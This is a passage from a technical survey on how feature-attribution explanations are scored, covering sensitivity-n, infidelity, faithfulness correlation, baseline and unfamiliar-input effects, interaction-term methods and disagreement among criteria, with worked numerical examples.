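A low score does not necessarily mean that a method is bad. In the investment example, the slopes are (1.05, 10) and the removal effects are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so the slopes score −1 at n = 1 even though they correctly show where to put the next dollar. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the same mismatch with a related measure, based on how the output changes as features are removed in order of their attributions. On linear models for credit records and for photographs of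 skin lesions, plain slopes scored about the same as random numbers.

They also prove that an attribution vector achieves the best possible score on that measure if it satisfies sensitivity-n exactly for every n, and ranks the features consistently, throughout the sequence of removals. If the effect of removing any group from the starting input equals the sum of the group's attributions, then removing the k features with the highest attributions causes the largest drop possible for k features. The theorem requires exact sensitivity-n, so it doesn't apply to a vector like (2, 3, 4), which has the right total and perfect correlations but gives wrong sums for some smaller groups.

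### One hundred groups out of very many

The error of a correlation estimated from a random sample of groups depends mainly on the size of the sample. With 100 groups, the error is roughly 0.1 when the true correlation is near 0, even though 100 of the 50,176 single-pixel groups in a 224 by 224 picture cover only about 0.2% of it. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* argues that the approximation gets exponentially worse for larger images because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of features, which isn't quite right. Averaging over 1,000 inputs reduces the error to about 0.003, so it has little effect on the original comparisons between methods, but it has a large effect on a score for a single picture.

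Larger images do, however, make the correlation smaller relative to this noise. Individual scattered pixels in a large photograph barely affect the output, so even a good method may have a true correlation of 0.1, about as large as the typical error. With a true correlation of 0.5, the error would be only about 0.075.

Random scattering also limits what the score can test at large n. A 14 by 14 patch covers a quarter of an MNIST picture. A random half of the picture includes on average 98 of the patch's 196 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 6. Practically every group therefore removes about half of each region this size, instead of removing one region and leaving another intact. The score depends on small differences between pictures that are all speckled in much the same way.

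The same study proposes Seg-Sensitivity-n, which divides an image into segments (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and removes random sets of n segments instead of n pixels. To compare the two scores, the researchers computed each one 100 times on the same 256 images and divided the squared mean by the variance of the repeated values. This signal-to-noise ratio was higher for the segmented score on all eight datasets, by a large margin for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and a smaller one for low-resolution images. On the large photographs, the segmented score also ranked the attribution methods more consistently across images.

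Both results concern repeatability, and a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. The segmented version is also flawed because it gives each segment the average attribution of its pixels, whereas sensitivity-n requires the sum. Consider a linear model in which every pixel contributes 1. Removing a segment of 10 pixels lowers the output by 10, and removing one of 1,000 pixels lowers it by 1,000, but both segments have an average attribution of 1. Correct attributions would have an undefined score because the segment values do not vary. Segments of roughly equal size reduce the problem, and summing the attributions would avoid it.

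### Different metrics, different winners

The study that introduced Seg-Sensitivity-n also compared 14 quality metrics, including both versions of the sensitivity-n score, on more than a dozen attribution methods, using 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. Most metrics correlated only weakly with each other, even though almost all are meant to measure how accurate an explanation is. The researchers take this as a sign that the metrics capture different properties of attributions.

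The metrics disagree partly because some attributions are more detailed than others. On the larger images, methods that assign one value to a whole region did well on different metrics from methods that assign a separate value to every pixel. The metrics also test different pixels, since those that remove pixels in order of their attributions mostly test the highest-ranked ones, while the sensitivity-n score tests features chosen at random from the whole image.

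Rankings also differed between datasets. The researchers compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a slower method that averages DeepLIFT attributions over several reference images. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the two were much closer. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images for almost every metric. Choosing DeepLIFT for photographs because of its MNIST results would therefore have been a mistake by most of these metrics.

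The researchers recommend testing attribution methods separately for each use. In their trial run on ImageNet, they scored 64 images with all the metrics and dropped those that ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. Where several of the remaining metrics were strongly correlated, they kept only one. This is sensible, but it can't show which of the remaining metrics is right, because a metric could rank methods consistently due to a consistent bias.

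### The score in software

Quantus, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes a sensitivity-n function whose default settings differ from the original procedure. The documentation repeats the paper's description, in which groups are drawn uniformly at random, n goes up to 80% of the features, and results are averaged over about 1,000 inputs. But the function has no setting for the number of groups per input, and the documentation doesn't specify whether the correlation is computed over many groups from one input, as in the paper, or over many inputs.

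The distinction matters because the function also divides the attributions by their maximum by default. This doesn't affect a correlation over groups from one input, but it could remove the differences that a correlation over inputs is meant to measure. Suppose the correct attributions are (2, 1) for one input and (10, 5) for another. After the division both are (1, 0.5), so the sums no longer reflect that removing the first feature lowers one output by 2 and the other by 10. Anyone comparing a Quantus result with published scores should check this in the code of the version they use.

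The default output is a probability, whereas *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses raw class scores. Iselborn and colleagues compute explanations from raw scores but evaluate them on probabilities, which they describe as common practice. This mismatch can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose the log-odds of a prediction are the sum of three contributions, 8, 4 and 0. Attributions of (8, 4, 0) score 1 at n = 1 if removal effects are measured in log-odds. In probabilities, removing each feature in turn lowers the output by about 0.018, 0.0003 and 0, because the probability starts so close to 1 that only the largest change has a noticeable effect, and the score falls to about 0.87.

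Another toolkit, attribench, documents a procedure closer to the original. It removes random groups of n features and correlates the results with the summed attributions. The user sets the number of groups, the range of group sizes, how features are removed and the function applied to the output, and can remove segments instead of single features. A score reported without these settings is hard to interpret or reproduce.

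### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

The score attributes the whole effect of each removal to the features in the group. But a photograph with half of its pixels blanked out is unlike the model's training images, and the output may fall only because the image is unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, and it is still unresolved. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) lists unfamiliar inputs and dependence on the baseline among the flaws that affect almost all explanation methods. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* adds that the exact impact on metric scores is unclear.

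The correlation does offer some protection. Suppose that blanking any half of a picture lowers the output by 10 just because the result looks strange. Adding 10 to every removal effect doesn't change the correlation, but an exact comparison of sums and removal effects would be off by 10 for every group. The score is distorted when the effect of strangeness varies between groups of the same size. For example, black dots create many more sharp edges on a bright sky than on a dark forest, so a removal effect may partly reflect how bright the removed pixels were.

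The baseline used in scoring also favours methods that use the same baseline. In the running example, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 2, 2) with the baseline (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 4) with the baseline (0, 1, 0). Here are the scores of both vectors at n = 1:

| Attributions | Scored with baseline (0, 0, 0) | Scored with baseline (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | 1 | 0.28 |
| (1, 0, 4) | 0.28 | 1 |

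Each vector scores very well under its own baseline and poorly under the other. A benchmark that removes features by setting them to zero therefore favors methods that also use a zero baseline. Occlusion-1 benefits most, because at n = 1 the benchmark repeats the method's own calculation. If blacking out a pixel lowers the output only because the black pixel looks odd, Occlusion-1 still counts the drop as the pixel's contribution and scores 1.

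### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to fill the removed pixels with something less jarring. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* tests three fills and describes what is wrong with each:

- **The average value over the training data.** Pixels that were already near the average hardly change, and a large block of constant colour can still reveal the shape of what it replaced.
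- **Random values.** These destroy the information more thoroughly but add even more artificial edges.
- **A blurred copy of the picture.** It creates fewer edges but may leave some of the information in place.

On ImageNet, the researchers measured how well scores from different fills agreed for several metrics that remove or insert features in order of their attributions, though not for the sensitivity-n score. The rank correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.92. The researchers conclude that different fills mostly provide redundant information and advise choosing one in advance. That conclusion seems too generous for the lower end of the range, where the choice of fill affects which images get good scores. Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* shows how to vary the fill and other settings for faithfulness correlation, a close relative of the sensitivity-n score, and see how much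 the results change.

A more careful approach averages the output over many plausible replacements for the missing pixels, given their surroundings. Ancona and colleagues considered such a method for image patches but rejected it because it could take hours for a single image, improved only marginally on a fixed baseline, and relied on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it can't be used on other kinds of data.

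One can also remove fewer features. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* removed at most 15% of each picture in its tests that delete the most important pixels first, to limit the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The sensitivity-n curve goes up to about 80%. Stopping at 15% would make the removal effects more trustworthy, but would lose the part of the curve meant to show how large groups of features work together.

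Hooker and colleagues proposed a more radical solution called Remove And Retrain (ROAR). It deletes the features that an attribution method ranks highest from the whole dataset, retrains the model on the altered data and measures how much its performance drops. Blanked pixels should no longer disrupt the new model, since it was trained on them. ROAR requires a lot of computation because each combination of attribution method and fraction of removed features needs its own round of training.

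The bigger problem is that ROAR evaluates a retrained model instead of the original. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data, and the original model uses only the first. Removing the first feature would change the original model's output completely, but a retrained model can use the second and do just as well. The first feature would then appear unimportant under ROAR. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* leaves ROAR out for this reason, arguing that it measures which features are informative in the data rather than which ones a particular model uses. The paper also points out that the blanked pixels can carry information themselves, because the new model may learn to recognise the shape they form.

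Retraining is less of a problem if it happens before anyone explains the model. If a language model was trained on masked words, for example, missing words are normal inputs, and the removal effects describe the same model that makes the predictions. But this only helps developers who control the training. For existing models, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes calibration to offset the bias that missing features introduce, and the removal effects then depend on how good the calibration is.

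One can also avoid the question by building a model and a dataset whose relevant features are known in advance, as in the AttributionLab benchmark. However, a method that passes on such a model may still fail on one that learned its own features.

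## Measuring the gap between summed attributions and output changes

The sensitivity-n score is a correlation, so attributions that add up to twice or half the output change can still score perfectly. Other scores reflect the size of the error. They start from the gap of a group S, which is its removal effect D(S) minus the sum of its members' attributions.

### The whole input as one group

For the group of all features, the gap is the output change minus the sum of the attributions. It is 0 exactly when the attributions are complete. Dividing it by the output change gives the relative gap that DFKI suggests. In the running example, x₁ + 4·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output changes by 5. The Occlusion-1 attributions (1, 4, 4) sum to 9, so the relative gap is 80% in absolute value.

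This check detects methods that lose part of the output or count it twice, but it can't distinguish between methods that are complete by construction, such as Kernel SHAP. Dividing by the output change also inflates the result when the output barely changes, because a gap of 0.1 is 2% of a change of 5 but ten times a change of 0.01.

### The part of the gap that no attribution vector can remove

A more demanding score averages the squared gap over all groups. The running example has seven. For (1, 2, 2), the sums fall short by 2 for the groups {2}, {3}, {1, 2} and {1, 3} and are exact for the other three, so the score is 4 · 4 / 7 ≈ 2.29.

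| Attributions | Sum (output change is 5) | Mean squared gap over seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values | 5 | 2.29 |
| (1, 4, 4), Occlusion-1 and Gradient × Input | 9 | 4.57 |
| (5, 0, 0), all credit to feature 1 | 5 | 9.14 |
| (1.5, 2.5, 2.5), the smallest possible gap | 6.5 | 1.43 |

The mean differs between (1, 2, 2) and (5, 0, 0), while the gap over the whole input is the same for both. The vector in the last row comes from a least-squares fit and isn't complete. Completeness concerns only one of the seven groups, the whole input, and the fit has an error of 1.5 there because that reduces the errors on the other groups.

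Even the best attribution vector scores 1.43. The other three score higher, by 0.86 for (1, 2, 2), 3.14 for (1, 4, 4) and 7.71 for (5, 0, 0), and a better choice of attributions would remove these excesses. Adding an interaction term to the explanation can remove the remaining 1.43. For (1, 4, 4), the term is −4 and counts whenever a group contains both feature 2 and feature 3. It lowers the prediction for {2, 3} from 8 to 4 and the prediction for all three features from 9 to 5. Every gap is then 0, and the four numbers sum to 1 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 5, so the explanation is also complete.

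The irreducible gap therefore measures how much any explanation with one number per feature must omit. If every group has nonzero weight, the gap is 0 exactly when the model is additive at that input and baseline. It grows with the square of the interaction, so changing the 4 in the example to 8 would raise it from 1.43 to 5.71. It also depends on the baseline and each group's weight.

Real inputs have too many groups of features to test them all, so researchers estimate the gap from a sample. A large photograph has far more attributions than the 1,000 or so groups in a typical sample, so attributions fitted to the sample can usually match all its removal effects exactly, however strongly the pixels interact. The gap is therefore informative only when measured on groups that were not used in the fit.

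### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues turned the mean squared gap into a general score, which they call infidelity:

infidelity = E[ (I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

The perturbation I is a random list of amounts to subtract from the features, and E is the average over perturbations. The explanation Φ is in units of output per unit of input, like a slope, and it predicts an output change of I·Φ = I₁Φ₁ + … + I_NΦ_N. If subtracting I moves the features in a group S to their baseline values and leaves the others unchanged, I·Φ is the sum of the group's contributions, and the bracket is the negative of that group's gap. Drawing the seven groups of the running example equally often gives the last column of the table above.

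Infidelity uses squared error where the sensitivity-n score uses correlation, which Yeh and colleagues found harder to optimise. It also allows perturbations other than removing n features, such as moving the input to a baseline with random noise added, or to one of several baselines. For images, Yeh and colleagues propose removing random squares instead of scattered pixels.

For any choice of perturbations, they derive the explanation with the lowest infidelity. It amounts to a least-squares regression of the output changes on the perturbations:

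Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))]

The first factor corrects for features that tend to move together. In the running example, with seven equally likely groups, this gives the equations 4Φ₁ + 2Φ₂ + 2Φ₃ = 16, 2Φ₁ + 4Φ₂ + 2Φ₃ = 18 and 2Φ₁ + 2Φ₂ + 4Φ₃ = 18, whose solution is (1.5, 2.5, 2.5). Yeh and colleagues write the second factor with Integrated Gradients between x − I and x in place of the output change. The two versions are equal because Integrated Gradients is complete. Yeh and colleagues interpret the result as a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients.

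Several familiar methods are optimal for particular perturbations. Yeh and colleagues prove the results in the first four rows of this table, and the fifth comes from the calculation above.

| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity | Contributions in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| All features move to the baseline together | Every complete vector | Anything that sums to 5 |
| One feature at a time moves to the baseline | Occlusion-1 | (1, 4, 4) |
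| One feature at a time changes by a tiny amount | The slopes | (1, 4, 4) |
| Random groups move to the baseline, with Kernel SHAP's weights | Shapley values | (1, 2, 2) |
| All seven groups, equally often | Least-squares fit | (1.5, 2.5, 2.5) |

The first row has only one perturbation, and a single equation can't determine N unknowns, so the matrix in the formula has no inverse. Every complete vector then has an infidelity of 0. Completeness is thus the special case of zero infidelity on this one perturbation.

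The table also means that whoever picks the perturbations largely picks the winner. Yeh and colleagues compared methods on 50 images each from three datasets, with random squares as the perturbation:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | (only noise) |
| Least-squares fit to random squares | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

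The last method has the lowest infidelity throughout, as Yeh and colleagues expected, because it minimises the score they report. When they drew the perturbations with Kernel SHAP's weights instead, Kernel SHAP had the lowest infidelity. Values can't be compared across a row because infidelity is in squared units of the output, so a model with larger outputs has larger infidelities.

These published figures also include less of the error than the formula suggests. Yeh and colleagues multiplied each explanation by the factor β that minimizes its infidelity before scoring it, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* includes the same factor in its definition. In the running example, β is 1.29 for (1, 2, 2) and 0.70 for (1, 4, 4). Their mean squared gaps fall from 2.29 and 4.57 to 1.45 and 1.67, which removes most of the penalty for overshooting the total. β can also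 be negative, so (−1, −2, −2), which has every sign wrong, gets the same 1.45 as (1, 2, 2). Reporting β next to the score would solve the problem, since a value near 1 means that the attributions were already on the right scale.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They built pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied on the animal and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen participants saw explanations from four methods for both models and had to name the half that the model used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with gradients averaged over noisy copies, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 88% with the explanation that minimised infidelity. The infidelities were 0.55, 0.38, 0.35 and 0, so accuracy rose as infidelity fell. But participants did no better than guessing with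 three of the four methods, and the fourth had an advantage because its perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the picture, which were the two possible answers. With 32 judgements per method, the experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that people can use an explanation whose perturbations fit their question.

### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined a measure of faithfulness that many later studies use alongside infidelity. It is the sensitivity-n score for a single n, with any baseline allowed instead of only zero. Because the score is a correlation, it doesn't measure the size of the gap between the summed attributions and the output change.

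Their results for a model that predicts sepsis from intensive-care records show how much the remaining choices matter. The table covers five of the six methods they tested.

| Method | Groups of 10, zero baseline | Groups of 10, average baseline | Groups of 20, zero baseline | Groups of 20, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | **0.84** | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.59 | **0.58** | 0.38 | 0.45 |
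| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.51 | **0.68** | 0.51 |
| Plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | **0.63** |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

A different method scores best in each column. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that faithfulness rises with group size until the groups contain all the informative features, but DeepLIFT's score halves between the first column and the third. They also find that Kernel SHAP is the most faithful method on smaller datasets. One of these, Iris, has four features and so only six possible pairs per input.

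The experiment may not measure what the definition describes. The definition is a correlation across many groups of features from one input, but Bhatt and colleagues seem to have removed one random group from each of at least 50 inputs and computed the correlation across inputs. They also seem to have first scaled every explanation to the same length, which causes the same problem as the default scaling in Quantus.

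The measure is still used. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for sets of interacting pixels in image classifiers, reports that its method had a higher faithfulness correlation than five others on every dataset and network tested. This result is evidence about the relative importance of groups of pixels, but not about whether the attributed amounts are correct.

### Training an attribution map to close the gap

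Weiss Haddad and colleagues use the gap to produce explanations, which they evaluate with other measures. They define their completeness gap for a mask that keeps some pixels of an image and blacks out the rest. The gap is the model's output on the masked image, minus its output on an all-black image, minus the summed attributions of the kept pixels.

If the attributions are complete, keeping a group gives a gap of the same size as removing all the other features, because the attributions of the two groups add up to the total output change. Otherwise the two gaps can differ. In the running example, the complete vector (1, 2, 2) has a mean squared gap of 2.29 whether groups are removed or kept. The overshooting vector (1, 4, 4) has a mean squared gap of 4.57 for removed groups and 13.71 for kept groups. Its entries match the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only feature 2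 yields an output of 0, not the attributed 4.

Their method, soft local completeness, works like this:

1. Draw random masks made of patches, each of which stays visible with a probability p.
2. Run the model once on each masked picture and record the outputs.
3. Start with some attribution map and adjust it for 500 steps to reduce the average squared gap, dividing each mask's squared gap by the number of visible pixels.

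With a single mask and a step size of 1, dividing the gap evenly among the visible pixels closes it exactly in one adjustment. If the mask shows only one pixel, that pixel must account for the whole output. When half the picture is visible, an even split is the neutral choice because the output doesn't reveal which pixels were responsible. Overlapping masks then sharpen the map. In the paper's illustration, a model gives an owl a score of 0.8 on the full picture and on three versions with different parts blacked out. Only a central stripe is visible in all four, so assigning 0.8 to the stripe and 0 to everything else closes all four gaps.

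Real pictures contain interactions, so no map closes every gap, which is why the word "soft" is used. Weiss Haddad and colleagues also add two penalties, one for large attributions and one for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. These make the map easier to look at but leave a larger gap than the smallest possible. The method adjusts the map only after the model has run, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

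They tested it against 14 other methods on four image classifiers. The main score was the difference between two curves that track the model's output, one as the highest-ranked pixels are added and the other as they are removed. On 10,000 ImageNet images, their method scored 51.4 with the convolutional network DenseNet201, against 46.7 for the best rival and 32.9 for Integrated Gradients. With the vision transformer ViT-Small, it scored 54.0 against 42.0. On FunnyBirds, a benchmark that removes whole body parts from birds and uses models trained on such removals, the margins were small: 0.78 against 0.73 with one network and 0.88 against 0.87 with another. The rival method DIX did better in a test of how well the maps outline the object in an image.

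The claim that every version of the method leads overall is somewhat too strong. One version monitors the main score during the adjustment and keeps the map that scores best, so its 56.4 on DenseNet201 is partly circular. The plain version did worse than a rival method on two of the eight ImageNet scores for that network. The remaining completeness gap does not appear in the paper's main tables. The results show that shrinking the gap over random masks yields a good ranking of pixels, but not how close the summed attributions came to the outputs.

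### Explanations with interaction terms

In principle, adding interaction terms can always close the irreducible gap, because a model's outputs on all the groups of features can be written as a sum of terms, one per group, as in the argument for Shapley's theorem. In the running example two terms are enough, 1 for feature 1 and 4 for the pair {2, 3}. This is the same information as (1, 4, 4) with an interaction of −4, except that the terms now measure the effect of adding features to the baseline. Both lists sum to 5.

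A complete list has 2^N − 1 terms, too many for a reader to use, so explanations limit the size of the groups. Even then, an MNIST image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs. A method that limits group size must also decide how to divide the larger interactions, which have no terms of their own, among the remaining terms.

An older answer from game theory, the Shapley interaction index, keeps the Shapley values for single features and adds a term for each group. In the running example, the single features get 1, 2 and 2 and the pair gets 4, for a total of 9. The Shapley values alone already sum to the output, 5, so once the group terms are added, the total no longer equals the output unless those terms cancel.

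*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses attributions that minimize the gap. Shapley values, which assign one number per feature, are the best fit to a model's outputs under Kernel SHAP's weights. Faith-Shap is the best fit under the same weights when groups of up to ℓ features also have terms, and all the terms must sum to the output change. Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only index of this best-fit kind that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and dummy, each extended to groups. With ℓ = 1 it gives the Shapley values, which are (1, 2, 2) in the running example. With ℓ = 2 it gives 1 for feature 1, 4 for the pair {2, 3} and 0 for everything else, which leaves no gap.

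The product x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline shows what happens when ℓ is too small. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, but the output is 0 when only one or two features are kept. The mean squared gap over the six groups of one or two features is 0.28. Faith-Shap with ℓ = 2 gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6, which again sums to 1, and the gap falls to 0.03. However, the three features now have negative values even though they never lower the output, so a smaller gap doesn't guarantee that the individual terms are easier to interpret.

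This matters most for language models, since words depend on each other and prompts are long. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter. It masks many random sets of words, records the outputs, and finds those few interactions using a Fourier transform over the masks and decoding techniques that exploit the sparsity. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 to 1,000 words increases it by only about half. It also grows with 2^b, where b controls how many interactions the method can find, so raising b from 4 to 8 multiplies the number of runs by 16.

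SPEX and its successor score an explanation by R², the share of the variation in output across masked inputs that the explanation reproduces. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average output scores 0. In the running example, the best prediction with one number per feature is −1 + z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is not. This prediction is off by 1 on each of the eight possible inputs, and its R² is 0.69. Allowing a term for the pair {2, 3} raises R² to 1. Because R² divides by the variation in the output, it can be compared across models, unlike infidelity.

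On this score SPEX clearly beat methods that give each feature one number, the best of which were Banzhaf values and LIME, a regression on randomly masked inputs. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) puts the advantage at 20%. Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap that weights all groups equally, matched SPEX on short inputs but needed too much computation to run on longer ones. Some other methods scored below 0 with the same number of model runs, meaning they did worse than guessing the average.

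*ProxySPEX* (2025) reached a similar fit with about a tenth of the model runs. It also took explanations with an R² above 0.9 and kept only their largest terms. About 200 terms were often enough to preserve the fit for classifying the sentiment of text and for captioning images. This is a tiny fraction of all possible terms, but still a long list for a person to read.

A high R² shows that the terms predict the model's output on masked text, which is unlike ordinary text. It is harder to check whether the terms correspond to anything meaningful. For questions that require facts from several documents, researchers compared SPEX's terms with the supporting facts that human annotators had marked. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* points out that the annotators marked words without grouping them, so the comparison can't confirm that SPEX combined the right words.

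### Testing the scores on decision trees

Testing whether such scores work requires explanations known to be correct. For this, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. They trained trees on 50,000 synthetic pictures of circles, squares and crosses, and treated the pixels that a tree tested to make a prediction as the true explanation. They then applied four scores to 2,000 other pictures. One dataset had a black background and the other had textured backgrounds, where blacking out pixels produced stranger pictures.

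| Score | Perfect value | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate (removes features without accumulating the changes) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (removes regions in order of attribution) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They left out sensitivity-n, arguing that it only gives a yes or a no. This is true of the property but not of the score.

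Their conclusion depends on the explanations being perfect, which there is good reason to doubt. The pixels are the right ones, but each pixel's number is its impurity importance, which measures how much splitting on that pixel reduced the impurity of the training data, not how much the pixel contributed to the output. If a tree outputs 5 when a pixel is off and 1 when it is on, and both cases are equally common, splitting on the pixel reduces the variance of the outputs by 4, so its importance is 4. On a picture where the pixel is on, removing it raises the output from 1 to 5, so its removal effect is −4. Importance is never negative, and it can also be large for a pixel that is already black, where blacking it out changes nothing. A working metric should give such an explanation a worse score.

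The infidelities confirm that something is wrong with the units. The formula that labels the pictures only produces values between −0.92 and 0.92, and a regression tree predicts averages of its training labels, so no perturbation can change the output by more than about 1.83. An explanation of 0 for every pixel would therefore have an infidelity of at most 3.4. Yet the supposedly perfect explanations averaged 5.99 on the easier dataset. An average of 86 million is only possible if the attributions are far too large for the outputs they are meant to explain.

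The comparison between the two columns still holds. The same procedure produced both sets of explanations, but the faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30 when the background changed. This fits the concern about unfamiliar inputs, although textures may also make impurity importance a worse proxy for contributions. Infidelity also varied widely between pictures, from 0 to 481 on the black background, so a few pictures can determine the average.

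### Why criteria reverse each other's rankings

Criteria can still disagree when the explanations are correct and in the right units. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a four-feature model in which a different explanation of the same output scores best on each of three criteria. The output is 20 with all features present, and removing each feature alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The criteria are infidelity for single-feature removals, sufficiency (how much the output drops if only the two highest-ranked features stay) and comprehensiveness (how much it drops if those two are removed).

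| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first vector is Occlusion-1, and no other vector can do better on single-feature removals. But its top two features produce little output together, since the output is 1 with only features 1 and 2 present and 7 with only features 2 and 3. This happens because the features interact and each criterion tests different groups of features, even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output.

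Shanklin and colleagues break each criterion into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation. They argue that the differences between criteria aren't measurement errors around a single true value. An attribution vector can be read as a prediction of output changes, a ranking, or a selection of important features, and it may be accurate on one reading and inaccurate on another. The constructed example proves only that reversals are possible, but the weak correlations among 14 metrics on image classifiers suggest that they are common in trained models.

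On this account, the choice of criterion depends on the use, and Shanklin and colleagues work through a legal example. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed computing Shapley values relative to an approved applicant and reporting the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method selects the same reasons as a version of faithfulness correlation that uses Kernel SHAP's weights.

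The researchers find legal support for one choice, the baseline, provided the baseline is an applicant near the approval threshold. One method in the official guidance compares applicants with those who scored at or slightly above the passing score. Their illustration used a much stronger baseline, an applicant at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's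 credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual removal effects would fix this notice but fail in other cases. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one changes nothing, so neither factor would appear in the notice. An explanation that includes a term for the pair has no gap in either case. A lender could then report that the short history and the heavy credit use count together, but the applicant would also need to know whether fixing one is enough.

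## Completeness as coverage of the model's reasons, and the missing metrics

A lender's notice can list two correct reasons for a rejection and leave out a third. Many authors would call such an explanation incomplete because it misses part of what the model used to reach its output, not because its numbers fail to add up. Below, coverage means the share of what the model used that an explanation captures, and completeness keeps its arithmetic sense.

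### The right sum with features missing

The running example, x₁ + 4·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, uses all three features to reach its output of 5. The attributions (5, 0, 0) satisfy completeness, but a reader who trusts them will conclude that the model did not use features 2 and 3, whose product contributed 4 of the 5 units. A plain list of features 1, 2 and 3, by contrast, includes every feature the model used but has no numbers to add up.

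Coverage also depends on what counts as one of the model's reasons. The attributions (1, 2, 2) sum to 5 and credit every feature, but they don't show that features 2 and 3 affect the output only in combination. The model x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ has the same attributions but no interaction. If the interaction counts as one of the model's reasons, (1, 2, 2) doesn't cover all of them.

Even with features as the units, the share covered depends on how we weight them. A list that names only feature 2 covers one of three features, or 33%. Removing that feature lowers the output by 4 out of 5, which would give 80%. Its Shapley value is 2 out of 5, which would give 40%. Measuring coverage therefore requires choosing both the units and the weights.

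### What different authors mean by a complete explanation

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. By this standard, the attribution (1, 2, 2) is only partly complete. It gives the right output for the full input, but it implies an output of 3 when feature 3 is removed, whereas the model returns 1.

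Gilpin and colleagues point out that a neural network can always be explained completely by listing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that list would contain about 50 million parameters and 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single picture. Nobody could read it, so they describe a trade-off between completeness and interpretability and recommend judging a method along the whole curve between the two. They worry most about the simple end of the curve, because people prefer simple descriptions, and developers who test explanations only on people may end up with persuasive rather than transparent ones. They consider it unethical to simplify an explanation to win trust if users can't understand the limits of the simplification.

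Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, use "fidelity" for what Gilpin and colleagues call completeness, and divide it into soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if it is true to the model, and complete if it describes the model's "entire dynamic", which they define as giving enough information to compute the output for a given input. A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network is complete in this sense even if it imitates the network badly, because it always returns an output, but its mistakes make it less sound.

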